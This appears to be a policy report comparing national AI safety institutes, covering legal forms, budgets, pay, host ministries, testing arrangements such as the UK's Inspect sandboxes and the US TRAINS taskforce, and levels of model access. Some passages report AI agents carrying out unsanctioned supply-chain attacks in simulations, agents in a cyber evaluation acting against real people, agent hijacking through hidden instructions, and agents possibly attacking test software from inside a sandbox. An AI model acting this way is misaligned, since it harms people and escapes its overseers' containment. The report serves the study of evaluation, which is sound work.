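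A GmbH does not guarantee independence either. The government, as owner, would appoint the executive director, could issue instructions and would have extensive rights to information. Pralle and colleagues reasonably present these powers as the way to keep the company democratically accountable, but a minister could also use them to interfere. The articles of association could limit these powers, for example by barring instructions about the content of scientific findings while leaving the budget and general priorities to the government.

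The United States has a fifth form, the federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). A university, non-profit or other outside organisation runs it under a long-term agreement with the government agency that sponsors it. For example, the California Institute of Technology runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. An FFRDC can pay more than the civil service and gives its researchers some independence from ministers, but it depends on its sponsor for work and money.

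The table below compares the five. Its entries describe what usually happens, but a special law or generous exemption can change most of them.

| Form | Pay | Speed of hiring | Independence | Access to secrets | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry unit | Civil service scale, unless exempt | Slow, unless exempt | Low | Good | Direct, through the minister |
| Agency unit | Civil service scale | Slow, but can borrow staff at once | Low to medium | Good in a security agency | Through the agency and its minister |
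| University centre | University scale | Medium | High, while funding lasts | Poor | Weak, mainly through grants |
| State-owned company | Competitive if a law allows it | Fast | Medium, since the owner can give instructions | Needs a legal basis | Through the owner's rights and the budget |
| FFRDC | Closer to industry | Fast, once it exists | Medium to high | Through security clearances | Through the sponsor's agreement |

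The best legal form varies by country. The British case suggests that a country does not need to set up its laboratory as a company if its civil service can grant exceptions quickly. In Germany, the special law matters more than the legal form because the pay ban applies to both companies and agencies. Pralle and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unresolved whether a public-law body could obtain the same freedoms.

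### A National AI Laboratory beside the US centre

*A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, recommends that the Department of Commerce sponsor a new FFRDC called the National AI Laboratory. The US centre, which belongs to the same department, would oversee the laboratory and coordinate standards and technical policy within government. The laboratory would do the large-scale technical work, from basic research on how to measure AI to rapid tests of new models.

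If the US centre needed to know whether a new foreign model contained a hidden weakness, it would put the question to the laboratory, whose researchers would choose the method and run the tests. The centre would then check the work and turn the result into advice for government buyers. To support this arrangement, the Federation cites an expert panel on FFRDCs, which found that the best sponsors set only "the what" and leave "the how" to the laboratory. The Federation also recommends that the two organisations exchange staff, so that the people asking the questions understand what a test can show.

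American procurement rules allow an agency to set up an FFRDC only if the government has enough expertise to evaluate its work, and the Federation expects the US centre to supply that expertise. But an FFRDC was proposed because the government struggles to hire such experts. If the centre has too few of them, it will be unable to tell a careful evaluation from a poor one, and the laboratory will in effect supervise itself. Creating a laboratory therefore does not justify cutting the centre's own technical staff.

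Too much oversight can also harm the relationship. When the Department of Energy increased oversight of its FFRDCs after concerns about how it managed them, people worried about micromanagement and lost flexibility. The Federation acknowledges that some FFRDCs have also drifted beyond their original missions.

Drift is a particular danger here because the proposed mission is already wide. It includes evaluations, security research, and support for export controls, trade negotiations and the sale of American AI abroad. DFKI researchers also proposed a broad mandate for Germany, but with work and health in place of trade. The same laboratory might have to report that an American model is unsafe and help the department promote American models to foreign buyers, who would then have reason to doubt its favourable results. The laboratory would be more credible if it supplied measurements to trade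 officials and left promotion to them.

The Federation describes two possible sizes for the laboratory. The smaller one, a prototype called the Testbed for AI Competitiveness and Knowledge, would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. It could not cover the whole mission, but it could show sooner whether the idea works. The Federation compares the full laboratory to the Software Engineering Institute, an FFRDC at Carnegie Mellon University that works mainly for the US defence department and has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million.

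Either size would take time to set up. The sponsor has to show that no existing organisation can meet the need, publish at least three notices over 90 days, obtain a review from the White House budget office, and choose an operator. It then signs a renewable agreement of up to five years. Recent FFRDCs took about 18 months from the first announcement. The National Cybersecurity FFRDC took 17 months, from its first notice in April 2013 to the contract award in September 2014. The operator may then still have to hire most of its staff. Developers can release several generations of models in that time, so the US centre would have to keep testing while the laboratory was being built, and could also write the first research questions.

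### Pay and the cost of a laboratory

The Software Engineering Institute has a budget of $130 million a year for 700 people, or about $186,000 per person. As a first estimate, a laboratory of 60 people would cost about $11 million a year at that rate, before any extra computing. The per-person figure includes administration and buildings, so the average salary must be lower.

An AI laboratory would probably need more than $11 million. The Federation reports that people who join AI companies straight after a doctorate often receive twice the cap on pay for most US government workers, and that senior researchers receive five times the cap or more. Some also own shares in their employers, which can be worth more than their salaries and would create a conflict of interest if they kept them after joining the laboratory.

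If 35 of the 60 people cost the Software Engineering Institute's average, 20 specialists cost twice that, and five senior researchers cost five times that, the total rises to about $18.6 million, two thirds more than the first estimate. A quarter of the total pays for the five senior researchers. These multiples are illustrative, because the Federation compares salaries with a pay cap rather than with the full cost of an employee, but they show that the mix of staff affects the budget more than a small change in their number.

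Other figures also suggest that the first estimate is low. Bitkom puts the UK institute's annual budget at just over €76 million and its staff at more than 250, which is roughly €300,000 per employee. At that rate, sixty people would cost about €18 million, though the comparison is loose because the UK budget pays for more than salaries. The Federation's prototype would cost $500,000 per employee if "dozens" of staff meant 60 and "a few tens of millions" meant $30 million.

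Computing costs explain part of the difference. Training a large model from scratch can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, but a laboratory that tests models can use ones that developers have already trained. The Federation still expects its experiments to need millions of dollars of computing a year. A government that budgets only for staff may leave its researchers without enough computing to run their experiments.

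A budget can also become outdated quickly. Pralle and colleagues cite a report from the payroll company Rise, which found that pay for specialists in AI safety and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) has risen by 45% since 2023. A public salary that matched the market in 2023 and has not changed since would now be about 31% below it. An institute that needs a new exemption from the finance ministry for every pay increase will keep losing people while it waits.

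No public laboratory can match the highest offers, but it may not have to. The Federation points out that many leading industry researchers have looked for university posts despite drastically lower salaries, because they want to choose their own problems and publish the results. Bitkom also thinks the mission, the ability to act quickly and the quality of colleagues will attract people more than money, although it still wants DE-AISI to be able to pay above the public scales. The more of its work an institute with a national security mandate keeps secret, the less freedom to publish it can offer researchers. It could promise them some time for open research and tell them before they sign which projects they will be unable to discuss.

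Bitkom wants at least €100 million for DE-AISI's first two years and at least €75 million a year after that, while other German proposals start at €60 million a year. Bitkom would release the money in stages, as the institute succeeds in hiring leading experts. This limits how much public money is spent if the institute fails to hire the right people. It could also deter those experts, who may hesitate to leave a secure job for an institute whose funding depends on whether others join. The government could instead guarantee the full sum for several years and make only the creation of new posts depend on progress. Either way, the government should hire the technical director first, because Bitkom concludes from the British experience that good researchers follow a leader with a strong reputation.

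### The parent ministry and the city

The host ministry matters because it usually controls the institute's budget and hears its findings first. Bitkom proposed that the digital ministry take a clear lead and involve the chancellery and the interior and defence ministries. The digital and interior ministries instead set up the institute jointly, with the BSI covering cybersecurity and BNetzA covering safety more broadly, according to Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026). Joint control brings in technical and security expertise and makes it harder for either minister to steer the institute alone. It may also slow decisions that both ministries must approve, including urgent hiring. To limit these delays, the ministries could let the director approve spending on staff and computing up to a fixed amount and refer only larger questions to them.

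The nucleus has a more serious problem, since both of its parent agencies are regulators. BNetzA recently became Germany's central office for enforcing the EU's AI Act. Pralle and colleagues write that developers might worry that BNetzA could use information they share with the institute to ask the European Commission to act against them. They suggest that DE-AISI share only general findings with the two agencies and keep details about individual developers confidential. This confidentiality is hard to guarantee while the institute consists largely of the agencies' own resources. Separate staff, files and computer systems would help in the first phase, and a separate legal body would make the promise more believable in the second.

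The choice of city attracted more public campaigning than any of this, although Wählisch thinks the mandate and the institute's relations with other agencies matter far more. Bavaria campaigned for Munich, and members of the federal parliament supported Dresden and Darmstadt. Saarland offered to help with the rent and made a detailed case for Saarbrücken, which has a university, DFKI, the CISPA cybersecurity centre, two Max Planck institutes and branch offices of both the BSI and BNetzA.

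Pralle and colleagues prefer Berlin because an institute that advises several ministries, sometimes at short notice and with classified material, benefits from being near them. Germany's foreign intelligence service moved its headquarters from Bavaria to the capital for similar reasons. Pralle and colleagues also expect recruitment to be easier in Berlin. The argument for Saarbrücken rests partly on regional policy, since Germany has long spread federal institutions across the country and Saarland wants to replace older industries with technology.

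These aims are easier to combine than the competition between cities suggests. Advisers who brief ministers need to be in Berlin, but researchers can run many tests elsewhere. DE-AISI could keep its headquarters in Berlin and later open a research group in Saarbrücken. However, splitting a team of 60 between two cities would make it harder for the people who run the tests to work with those who explain them. Saarland's economy minister has said the state will try again in the second phase. Until the government decides, DE-AISI has to recruit people without being able to tell them which city they will work in long term or what kind of organisation will employ them.

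## How existing institutes organise their testing

DE-AISI still has to decide how to organise its testing, but nine other countries and the EU have arrangements it could copy. Some have one organisation that does nearly everything. In others, a small office coordinates agencies, universities or contractors, which do most of the technical work.

Institutes differ in who designs the tests, who runs them, whose computers they use and who approves the results. An institute that leaves the design to others may never answer its own government's question. Whoever approves the results can delay or soften a bad one. Governments have published much more about design and staffing than about approval, so for several countries the account here of who approves results is partly a guess.

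### The UK institute's own teams

The UK's AI Security Institute designs and runs most of its tests itself. By November 2024 its staff had spent thousands of hours building tests for cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and effects on society. It reported at the time that it could run several testing exercises at once on models from different developers.

The AI Security Institute's teams specialise by risk, as the labels on its *Blog* show. Besides the Chem-Bio and Engineering teams, there is a Red Team, which attacks safeguards and checks whether models act against their users' intentions. In September 2026 the team reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such an attack hides malicious code in software that other people will install. The Human Influence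 team studies effects on users. In June 2026 it published a test, in five languages, of whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked.

The institute had more than 30 researchers in May 2024. The science ministry's last annual report (DSIT, 2026) says it had more than 100 technical staff in the year to March 2026, and that they had tested over 30 of the most advanced models. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in the whole institute in May 2026, while Bitkom counts more than 250. The New York Times figure probably covers only technical staff, because the institute also has policy, operations and strategy staff.

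The AI Security Institute's budget also has two official figures. In June 2026, the institute's *About* page listed £66 million per financial year. DSIT set aside £240 million for the four financial years from 2026–27, an average of £60 million a year. Both figures predate the £120 million that the government announced in October. A budget of £60 million works out to about £600,000 a year per technical employee, but that money also pays for computing, research grants and other staff.

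Pay below the senior leaders is capped at £145,000. According to The New York Times, many employees turned down packages worth millions at AI companies for what some of them called a government "tour of duty". The phrase suggests that they don't plan to stay, so the institute has to make sure its tests still work after the people who wrote them leave.

The AI Security Institute's tests use three sets of computers. Closed models run on their developers' servers, and the institute sends them questions from outside. Agents' commands run on the institute's own research platform, which is on Amazon's commercial cloud, according to the institute's account of a security exercise. For the largest open-weight models, the institute can use public supercomputers, to which it has priority access. Renting from Amazon is quick and flexible, but Amazon has a stake in the results because it develops AI models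 and has invested in Anthropic.

Approval matters in such a laboratory both for the safety of a test and for its findings. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the AI Security Institute, describes safety decisions made case by case between technical leads and "senior responsible owners", the civil service's term for the officials who answer for a project. The institute publishes some results under its own name and shares others only with certain agencies and companies, but it has said little publicly about who makes the final decision in either case.

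### The move to the Cabinet Office

The UK institute moved from the science ministry, DSIT, to the Cabinet Office in 2026, so sources differ on where it sits. It had been part of DSIT since its foundation, and its website still placed it there in June. In July the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the ministry. The government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, published on 22 July 2026, assigns responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, and Civil Service World's *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* confirms this. A few sources instead name the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. This new body houses Number 10 and the core functions of the Cabinet Office, so the difference hardly matters in practice.

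The institute is now closer to the prime minister, and warnings from its staff pass through fewer ministries. Personal ties already helped before the move. In June 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

The new host, however, has a conflict of interest. The Cabinet Office now also leads the adoption of AI across the civil service, and a new taskforce at the centre of government is to "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth and public services. If the institute found a serious flaw in a model that departments were about to introduce, the finding would embarrass its own host. Having testers and buyers in the same department could also get the flaw fixed sooner. The outcome depends on whether the institute can publish its findings,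 or at least share them with other departments, without the buyers' consent.

### Inspect, the institute's test software

The UK institute runs many of its frontier evaluations on Inspect, software whose code it made public in May 2024. A test written in Inspect consists mainly of a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow, and a scorer that marks the outcome. The software also keeps a detailed log, so others can later check what the model did or run the same test on another model.

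For agents, Inspect keeps the model apart from the place where its commands take effect. Suppose a model has to find a hidden file on a simulated network:

1. Inspect sends the task to the model, which may be on the developer's servers.
2. The model replies with a command that it wants to run, such as a search for open connections.
3. Inspect passes the command into a sandbox, an isolated environment with the simulated network inside it.
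4. The sandbox returns the output, and Inspect sends it back to the model.
5. The exchange continues until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit, and the scorer checks whether it found the file.

Inspect, the software that runs the test, is outside the sandbox, so an agent that damages everything inside the sandbox still has no direct control over it. The institute acknowledges that a future agent might attack Inspect from inside the sandbox, for example by returning output that makes Inspect run harmful code.

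The institute offers three kinds of sandbox. Docker Compose is the easiest to set up, Kubernetes can imitate larger systems and start or stop parts of them on demand, and Proxmox gives high-risk tests a stronger barrier by running them in virtual machines. A guide helps staff decide how far to restrict the agent's tools, its access to the host computer and its access to outside networks. These restrictions are separate, so an agent that cannot break into the host computer can still do harm over an open internet connection.

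A laboratory needs more than Inspect to run. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* describes a guide that the AI Security Institute published in June 2026 to its equipment, which has five layers. The first two are the test software and the sandboxes. The third controls the cost of calls to developers' models and records the calls. The fourth gives each researcher a machine, data and computing power, and the fifth runs the largest open-weight models on supercomputers. The institute says teams that attempt serious evaluation usually have to build much of this from scratch, so a new institute could save a good deal of engineering time by starting from the guide.

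Apollo Research, a private evaluator, dropped its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, because building some of the same features itself would have taken months. METR, the non-profit formerly called ARC Evals, built its cloud platform on Inspect. The UK institute also helped the US centre adopt the sandboxes. By June 2026 more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect's main code, and a companion collection offered over 200 ready-made evaluations.

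A small institute can therefore begin testing without writing its own software, but it should not rely on the ready-made collection for its most important findings. Most of the collection's tests use public benchmarks, whose questions may be in a developer's training data, by accident or otherwise. A high score may then show only that the model was trained on the answers. An error in shared software also affects every institute that uses it, so if a faulty scorer marks failures as successes, two institutes that use it will get the same wrong result.

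### The US centre and the TRAINS taskforce

The US centre's $10 million a year, which ABC News reported in November 2026, is about an eighth of the British budget. At the Software Engineering Institute's average cost per person, it would pay for 54 people, with nothing left for extra computing.

The centre still designs and runs some tests of its own. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) lists automated tests of software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, quick assessments of new Chinese models, and research on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an agent will read. For the hijacking tests, the centre's staff built a replica of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. They also wrote an evolutionary search program that tries many attacks, keeps and varies the ones that work best,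 and tries again. They measure how hard a model is to hijack by how much effort the program needs. According to NIST, standard security benchmarks often make models look safer than they are, because real attackers adapt.

The centre turns to other parts of government for help with chemical, biological, nuclear and military questions. In November 2024 it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members: the defence department, including the National Security Agency; the energy department and ten of its national laboratories; the homeland security department, including the civilian cybersecurity agency; and the National Institutes of Health. Each member lends experts, equipment and other resources, and the members develop tests and assess models together.

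To test whether a model gives useful help with nuclear material, for example, the centre's engineers could prepare the model and the test software, and scientists from the energy department's laboratories could write the questions and judge the answers. The taskforce then passes its findings to the national security agencies that can use them. The UK institute gets some of this expertise by hiring people from the intelligence agencies, while the American experts stay in their own agencies and share their time with the taskforce.

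In May 2026, the centre announced new agreements with developers. It said the agreements would support testing in classified environments and that evaluators from other agencies could take part through TRAINS. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*.

The taskforce was active in May 2026, when NIST updated its announcement to say that participants now came from more than ten agencies. There is no public sign that the government has dissolved it since, but there is no clear evidence of recent work either. The centre stopped publishing its reports in the summer, and members of Congress began asking why in August. It is unclear whether the taskforce is as active as before or now does little work.

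The centre's leadership has been unstable for longer. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also acting director, and would normally approve the centre's results. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, describes a different line of command. Three senior officials from the centre were to move to the White House and report to two officials there: Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier.

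Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others expect the centre to get more attention, and perhaps more money, by being closer to the president. Both could be right. The British institute also moved closer to the head of its government in 2026, but it has continued to publish, including an unflattering account of its accident. The American centre's silence is therefore more worrying than its new reporting line, although nobody has shown that one caused the other.

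The $10 million understates what the United States spends on testing, because other agencies contribute their own people and equipment. By March 2026 the centre also had agreements with outside partners, including METR, the RAND research institute, the biosecurity group SecureBio and Carnegie Mellon University. Some of these agreements give it access to private test questions. More than 290 organisations belonged to its wider consortium. But the centre still needs its own staff to manage these relationships and notice when a partner's test is poor.

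### Institutes hosted by research organisations

Singapore and South Korea put their institutes inside research organisations. Singapore's began as the Digital Trust Centre, which was founded at Nanyang Technological University in 2022 and renamed in May 2024. Its funding was S$10 million a year as of 2024. University researchers work on test methods, while the regulator IMDA contributes practical test tools such as AI Verify. Companies can run these tools on their own computers to test their own applications. The university can publish its research as usual, but IMDA presumably has more say over what becomes official guidance.

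South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 under the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state-funded research body. That year, it planned for at least 30 staff and a tentative annual budget of 10 to 20 billion won. The institute could use ETRI's engineers and computers from the start, but its work may come to resemble ETRI's other projects, which aim to advance Korean technology. Testers need to know that they can publish a poor result for a Korean model, even if their ETRI colleagues helped to build it.

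Canada divides the work between a ministry and researchers outside it. The institute, founded in November 2024, belongs to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada and has C$50 million over five years. CIFAR, a research organisation that funds academic teams, runs the programme in which scientists propose their own projects. The National Research Council, a federal agency, handles projects that the government requests. This lets Canada draw on a strong community of academic AI researchers who would probably never join a ministry. But academics choose questions that interest their field, and a two-year project would finish too late to help a minister decide what to do about a model that comes out next month.

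### A ministry unit and three kinds of network

Australia chose a simpler form, a unit within the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It announced the institute in November 2025 with A$29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year. The general manager, Kate Conroy, also leads work on responsible AI in the Royal Australian Air Force. The minister can give such a unit a clear task and see its results at once, but with so little money it will have to use many methods developed elsewhere. In May 2026 it agreed with the UK institute to share research findings and work together on good practice in evaluation.

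Japan's institute, founded in February 2024, is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body for IT policy and skills. It had about 23 people in 2024. A secretariat with six teams does the daily work, and a steering committee and a council that includes the relevant ministries and agencies sit above it. The institute's early publications included guides to red teaming and to what an AI safety evaluation should cover. Companies can use these to test their own systems in-house. The institute can therefore influence many more tests than its staff could run, but it sees few of the results unless companies choose to share them.

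The French institute, INESIA, is a network with almost no organisation of its own. The government created it in January 2025 from four existing bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computing research institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a group of data specialists that supports regulators. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security and a department of the economy ministry jointly coordinate them. Each member keeps its own staff, computers and budget.

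This gave France experienced testers from the first day, with a good range of expertise. LNE has long measured the performance of products, and ANSSI can handle secrets. But a director who wants to move ten people from one topic to another has to persuade the organisations that employ them. The coordinators would also need a rule for settling disputes before a minister saw the result, for example if ANSSI judged a model dangerous and Inria thought the test was flawed.

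India's electronics and IT ministry announced its institute in January 2025. Under what India calls a "hub and spoke" structure, a central office assigns projects to universities, including the Indian Institutes of Technology, and to companies and other partners. In 2024 the ministry had planned to draw the institute's initial funding, rather than an annual budget, from 200 million rupees set aside for safe and trusted AI.

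India wants tests based on its own data, languages and social conditions, which foreign institutes are unlikely to provide. A safeguard that works in English may fail in Tamil, and a bias test written in London may omit caste. Partners across India can supply the local knowledge, but they will need common rules for recording and scoring results so that the hub can compare their studies. The ministry consulted Meta, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI while planning the institute, so it should keep companies from helping to design tests of their own products.

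### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office, founded in 2024, can use its own staff or outside experts to evaluate a model. It belongs to the Commission's technology department and had more than 125 employees in 2025, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technical staff. That year it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million in total for technical help with AI safety, on topics that included chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Contractors can develop tests and tools, while staff decide what the Office needs.

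Responsibility for acting on test results is clearest in the EU, because the Commission enforces the AI Act. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and a contractor's report can support that decision but cannot replace it. The AI Office's own technical staff are therefore especially important, because they must be able to defend in court a test that someone else designed, against a developer who knows the model far better than they do.

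Contractors can have conflicts of interest, because the firms with the right skills often want to work for developers too. A firm that hopes for a contract with a developer has a reason to test that developer's model leniently. The Office can exclude firms with current ties to developers and require the others to declare past ones, but a strict rule might leave it with very few bidders.

### China's key laboratories

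China has several officially recognised AI safety laboratories, but they do a different job from the AI safety institutes. One is the Beijing Key Laboratory of Artificial Intelligence Safety and Superalignment. Chinese authorities, in this case the city's, give the title "key laboratory" to research groups in fields they want to promote. "Superalignment" means keeping control of AI that is far more capable than people and ensuring that it acts as people intend.

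The Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences leads the Beijing Key Laboratory of Artificial Intelligence Safety and Superalignment, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as partners. The laboratory has more than 50 researchers from fields including brain science, ethics and systems science, according to its *Laboratory Profile*. They want to combine outside supervision of an AI system with changes to its internal workings, and to try their methods on frontier models. Since March 2025 the laboratory has belonged to a group of seven organisations in Beijing that work on AI safety and governance, one of which specialises in safety and standards.

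This laboratory is closer to a university research centre than to Britain's institute, although the New York Times counts China among the countries with similar institutes. Its stated aims are to develop new theories and technologies and to train specialists. They don't include testing models before release or warning the government about particular ones. Its researchers design and run their own experiments, presumably on their own institutions' computers, and publish as academics do.

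China's compulsory checks take place elsewhere. Since August 2023, companies offering public chatbots that could influence opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. These checks deal largely with prohibited content, so they do not replace tests of whether a model can help with a virus. In foreign affairs, the closest counterpart to an institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which several universities and research organisations launched in February 2025. The Beijing laboratory would meet the definition of a national AI safety laboratory if it began to report regularly to the state on the dangers of specific models. It has 50 researchers, which is already more people than Japan's institute had in 2024.

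### Hosts, staff and budgets compared

The dates in the table matter because some figures are 2024 plans that the governments may have changed. "Unclear" means there is no reliable public figure for the institute alone.

| Institute | Host | Staff | Budget per year | Form of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | Over 100 technical (March 2026) | £66 million (June 2026); average of £60 million planned from 2026–27 | In-house teams by risk area |
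| United States | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Unclear | $10 million (November 2026) | Small centre with experts from other agencies |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | About 23 (2024) | Unclear | Guides and tools from a six-team secretariat |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University, with IMDA | Unclear | S$10 million (2024) | University research and a regulator's test tools |
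| South Korea | ETRI | At least 30 planned (2024) | 10–20 billion won, tentative (2024) | Unit in a research institute |
| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Unclear | C$10 million (five-year plan of 2024) | Research projects through CIFAR and a federal agency |
| France | Four existing bodies under joint coordination | Members' own staff | No separate figure | Shared among the members |
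| India | Electronics and IT ministry | Unclear | 200 million rupees as a starting sum (2024) | Hub with university and other partners |
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Unclear | About A$7.5 million (four-year plan of 2025) | Ministry unit |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Over 125, including non-technical staff (2025) | Unclear; about €9 million in contracts offered in 2025 | Own staff and contractors |
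| China (one Beijing laboratory) | Chinese Academy of Sciences, with two universities | Over 50 researchers (2026) | Unclear | Academic research |

The budgets cover different things. The British budget includes research grants, the American one leaves out the agencies in TRAINS, and the Canadian one pays for projects at universities. Even so, the gap between Britain and the rest is too large for these differences to explain. At 2025 exchange rates, the annual budgets for Singapore, South Korea, Canada and Australia are all between roughly $5 million and $15 million. That is close to the US centre's budget, but the US centre also has help from ten other agencies.

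### What the arrangements do well and badly

The differences are clearest when time is short. If a developer offers a new model two weeks before its release, an in-house laboratory like Britain's can give it to several teams on the first morning. The teams have tests ready, know the software, and have results from earlier models for comparison. This arrangement is the fastest and makes it easiest to learn from one test to the next.

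In-house testing is the most expensive arrangement, and a large staff attracts extra duties. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn the UK institute against overstretching its technical staff and against becoming a research funder, although the institute already has more than £15 million for grants. In-house testing can also leave too few outsiders to catch errors. When agents in one of the institute's cyber evaluations began to act against real people in July 2026, its security team took up to three days to notice. An in-house laboratory should therefore pay outsiders to repeat some of its tests and inspect its security.

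A centre that borrows experts, like the American one, would start the same two weeks by asking other agencies for people. It may get a nuclear scientist whom no AI institute could hire, at no cost to its own budget. But that scientist has another employer with other priorities, and the centre's chair cannot order the energy department to release the scientist for two weeks. Standing agreements would help if they covered named experts, security clearances and a promised number of days per year. The centre also needs enough permanent staff to run the test and remember how they ran the last one. Losing two directors in a year does more damage to a small coordinating office than to a laboratory with a hundred researchers, because much of the office's influence depends on personal contacts.

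Networks of universities and public bodies would struggle most with the deadline. A developer that shares an unreleased model wants to know exactly who can use it, and every partner adds people, computers and lawyers. The model might be released before all the partners had signed an agreement. These networks are better suited to questions that remain relevant beyond one release, such as how to test in Indian languages or how to measure uncertainty.

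A country with a small budget should probably not copy the British laboratory. At Britain's cost of about £600,000 per technical employee, Australia's annual budget would pay for about six. Six people cannot cover cyberattacks, biology, safeguards and manipulation, but they could become very good at one of these, or at testing in their country's languages and public services. They could run their tests on Inspect and read the larger institutes' results in the other areas. At least two or three of them should be able to design an evaluation from scratch, because an institute that can only run other people's tests will have trouble telling when a test is wrong.

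## Getting access to the models

A laboratory's access to a model limits what it can learn, however good its staff and software are. Access comes in roughly five levels, from the product on sale to the trained parameters. The time a laboratory gets before release also matters, since full access for two days can be less useful than limited access for a month.

### Five levels of access

At the lowest level of access, the tester uses the public product as any customer would. This works well for testing safeguards, because a malicious customer would face the same refusals and filters, but it is a poor way to measure ability. Suppose a model could answer 60% of a set of questions about chemical weapons but refuses nine in ten of them. If it refuses hard and easy questions at the same rate, it scores 6%. A model that refuses nothing but can answer only 6% of the questions would get the same score,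 yet the first model is far more dangerous, because anyone who got past its safeguards could get answers to the other 54%. The tester can't reliably correct the score by counting refusals, because the questions the model does answer may be the harmless ones. Developers' terms of use also often forbid attempts to defeat safeguards, so an institute may need permission even at this level.

The second level of access is a version with reduced safeguards. The developer switches off the filters around the model, or supplies a variant that it has not trained to refuse. The tester can then measure the 60% directly, and the gap between the two scores shows how much of the public's protection depends on the safeguards. This version is dangerous, so the developer and the tester need to tightly control who can use it.

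At the third level, the tester can read the model's written reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary, partly because competitors could train their own models on the full text. The full text helps a tester interpret failures. If an agent gives up halfway through a simulated attack, its reasoning may show that it lacked the knowledge, that a tool broke, or that it had noted the network looked like a test. But written reasoning is an incomplete record of how a model reached its answer, so the absence of warning signs in the text does not prove that nothing is wrong.

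The fourth level is permission to train the model further. The tester supplies worked examples, and the developer's servers adjust the model's parameters to fit them. If a few hundred examples raise a score from 10% to 50%, the model probably had most of the ability already and the first test failed to bring it out. Further training also shows what someone who stole a copy of the model could train it to do. The developer can usually see the examples, which is a drawback for a security institute because they may contain secrets.

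At the fifth level, the laboratory holds the model's weights (its trained parameters) and runs the model on its own computers, so the developer sees none of the questions. Researchers can examine the activity inside the model, change it and observe the effect, and they can repeat a test years later on exactly the same model. But the weights of a frontier model are an obvious target for spies, and running them takes large computers and some of the developer's software. As a compromise, the developer can keep the weights and run calculations that the testers request.

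Most tests do not need the fifth level. The main exception is testing with classified questions, which requires the laboratory to have either the weights or a secure system that hides its questions from the developer. The second and third levels probably offer the most benefit for the risk involved, since they remove the two most common reasons for misreading a low score.

### Time before release

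Suppose a laboratory needs three days to connect a new model to its software, ten to run its tests and five to check the results. If it got access 14 days before the release, it could not finish in time. With 30 days, it would have 12 left for the developer to fix a flaw and the laboratory to test the fix. With 90, it would have 72 left, perhaps enough to study how much the model helps people with laboratory work.

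The figures of 14, 30 and 90 days come from an American dispute. In May 2026 the White House drafted an executive order that invited developers to give the government up to 90 days of early access. Some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. The order that President Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, with shortening the period and keeping the scheme voluntary when others wanted it mandatory.

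"Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer can offer less and still comply. The period ends when the developer releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which may be well before the public can use it.

Starting tests early to allow more time can also make the results less accurate. Developers may keep training a model and adjusting the filters around it until shortly before release, so the laboratory may test a version that nobody will use. A long first test followed by a short test of the final version would solve most of this problem.

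### The American agreements

The US institute's August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were memoranda of understanding, which usually record what both sides intend without creating legally enforceable duties. Besides access to models before and after release, they provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the two companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

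The US centre signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had renegotiated its older agreements to match the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

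NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, so American testers often have the second level of access. NIST did not name the exceptions that "frequently" implies, or mention the model's reasoning, further training or the weights. The two announcements give no minimum number of days and no consequence for a developer that withholds a model. NIST presents the flexible drafting as a way to respond to rapid advances, which is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge whether a developer has kept its agreement.

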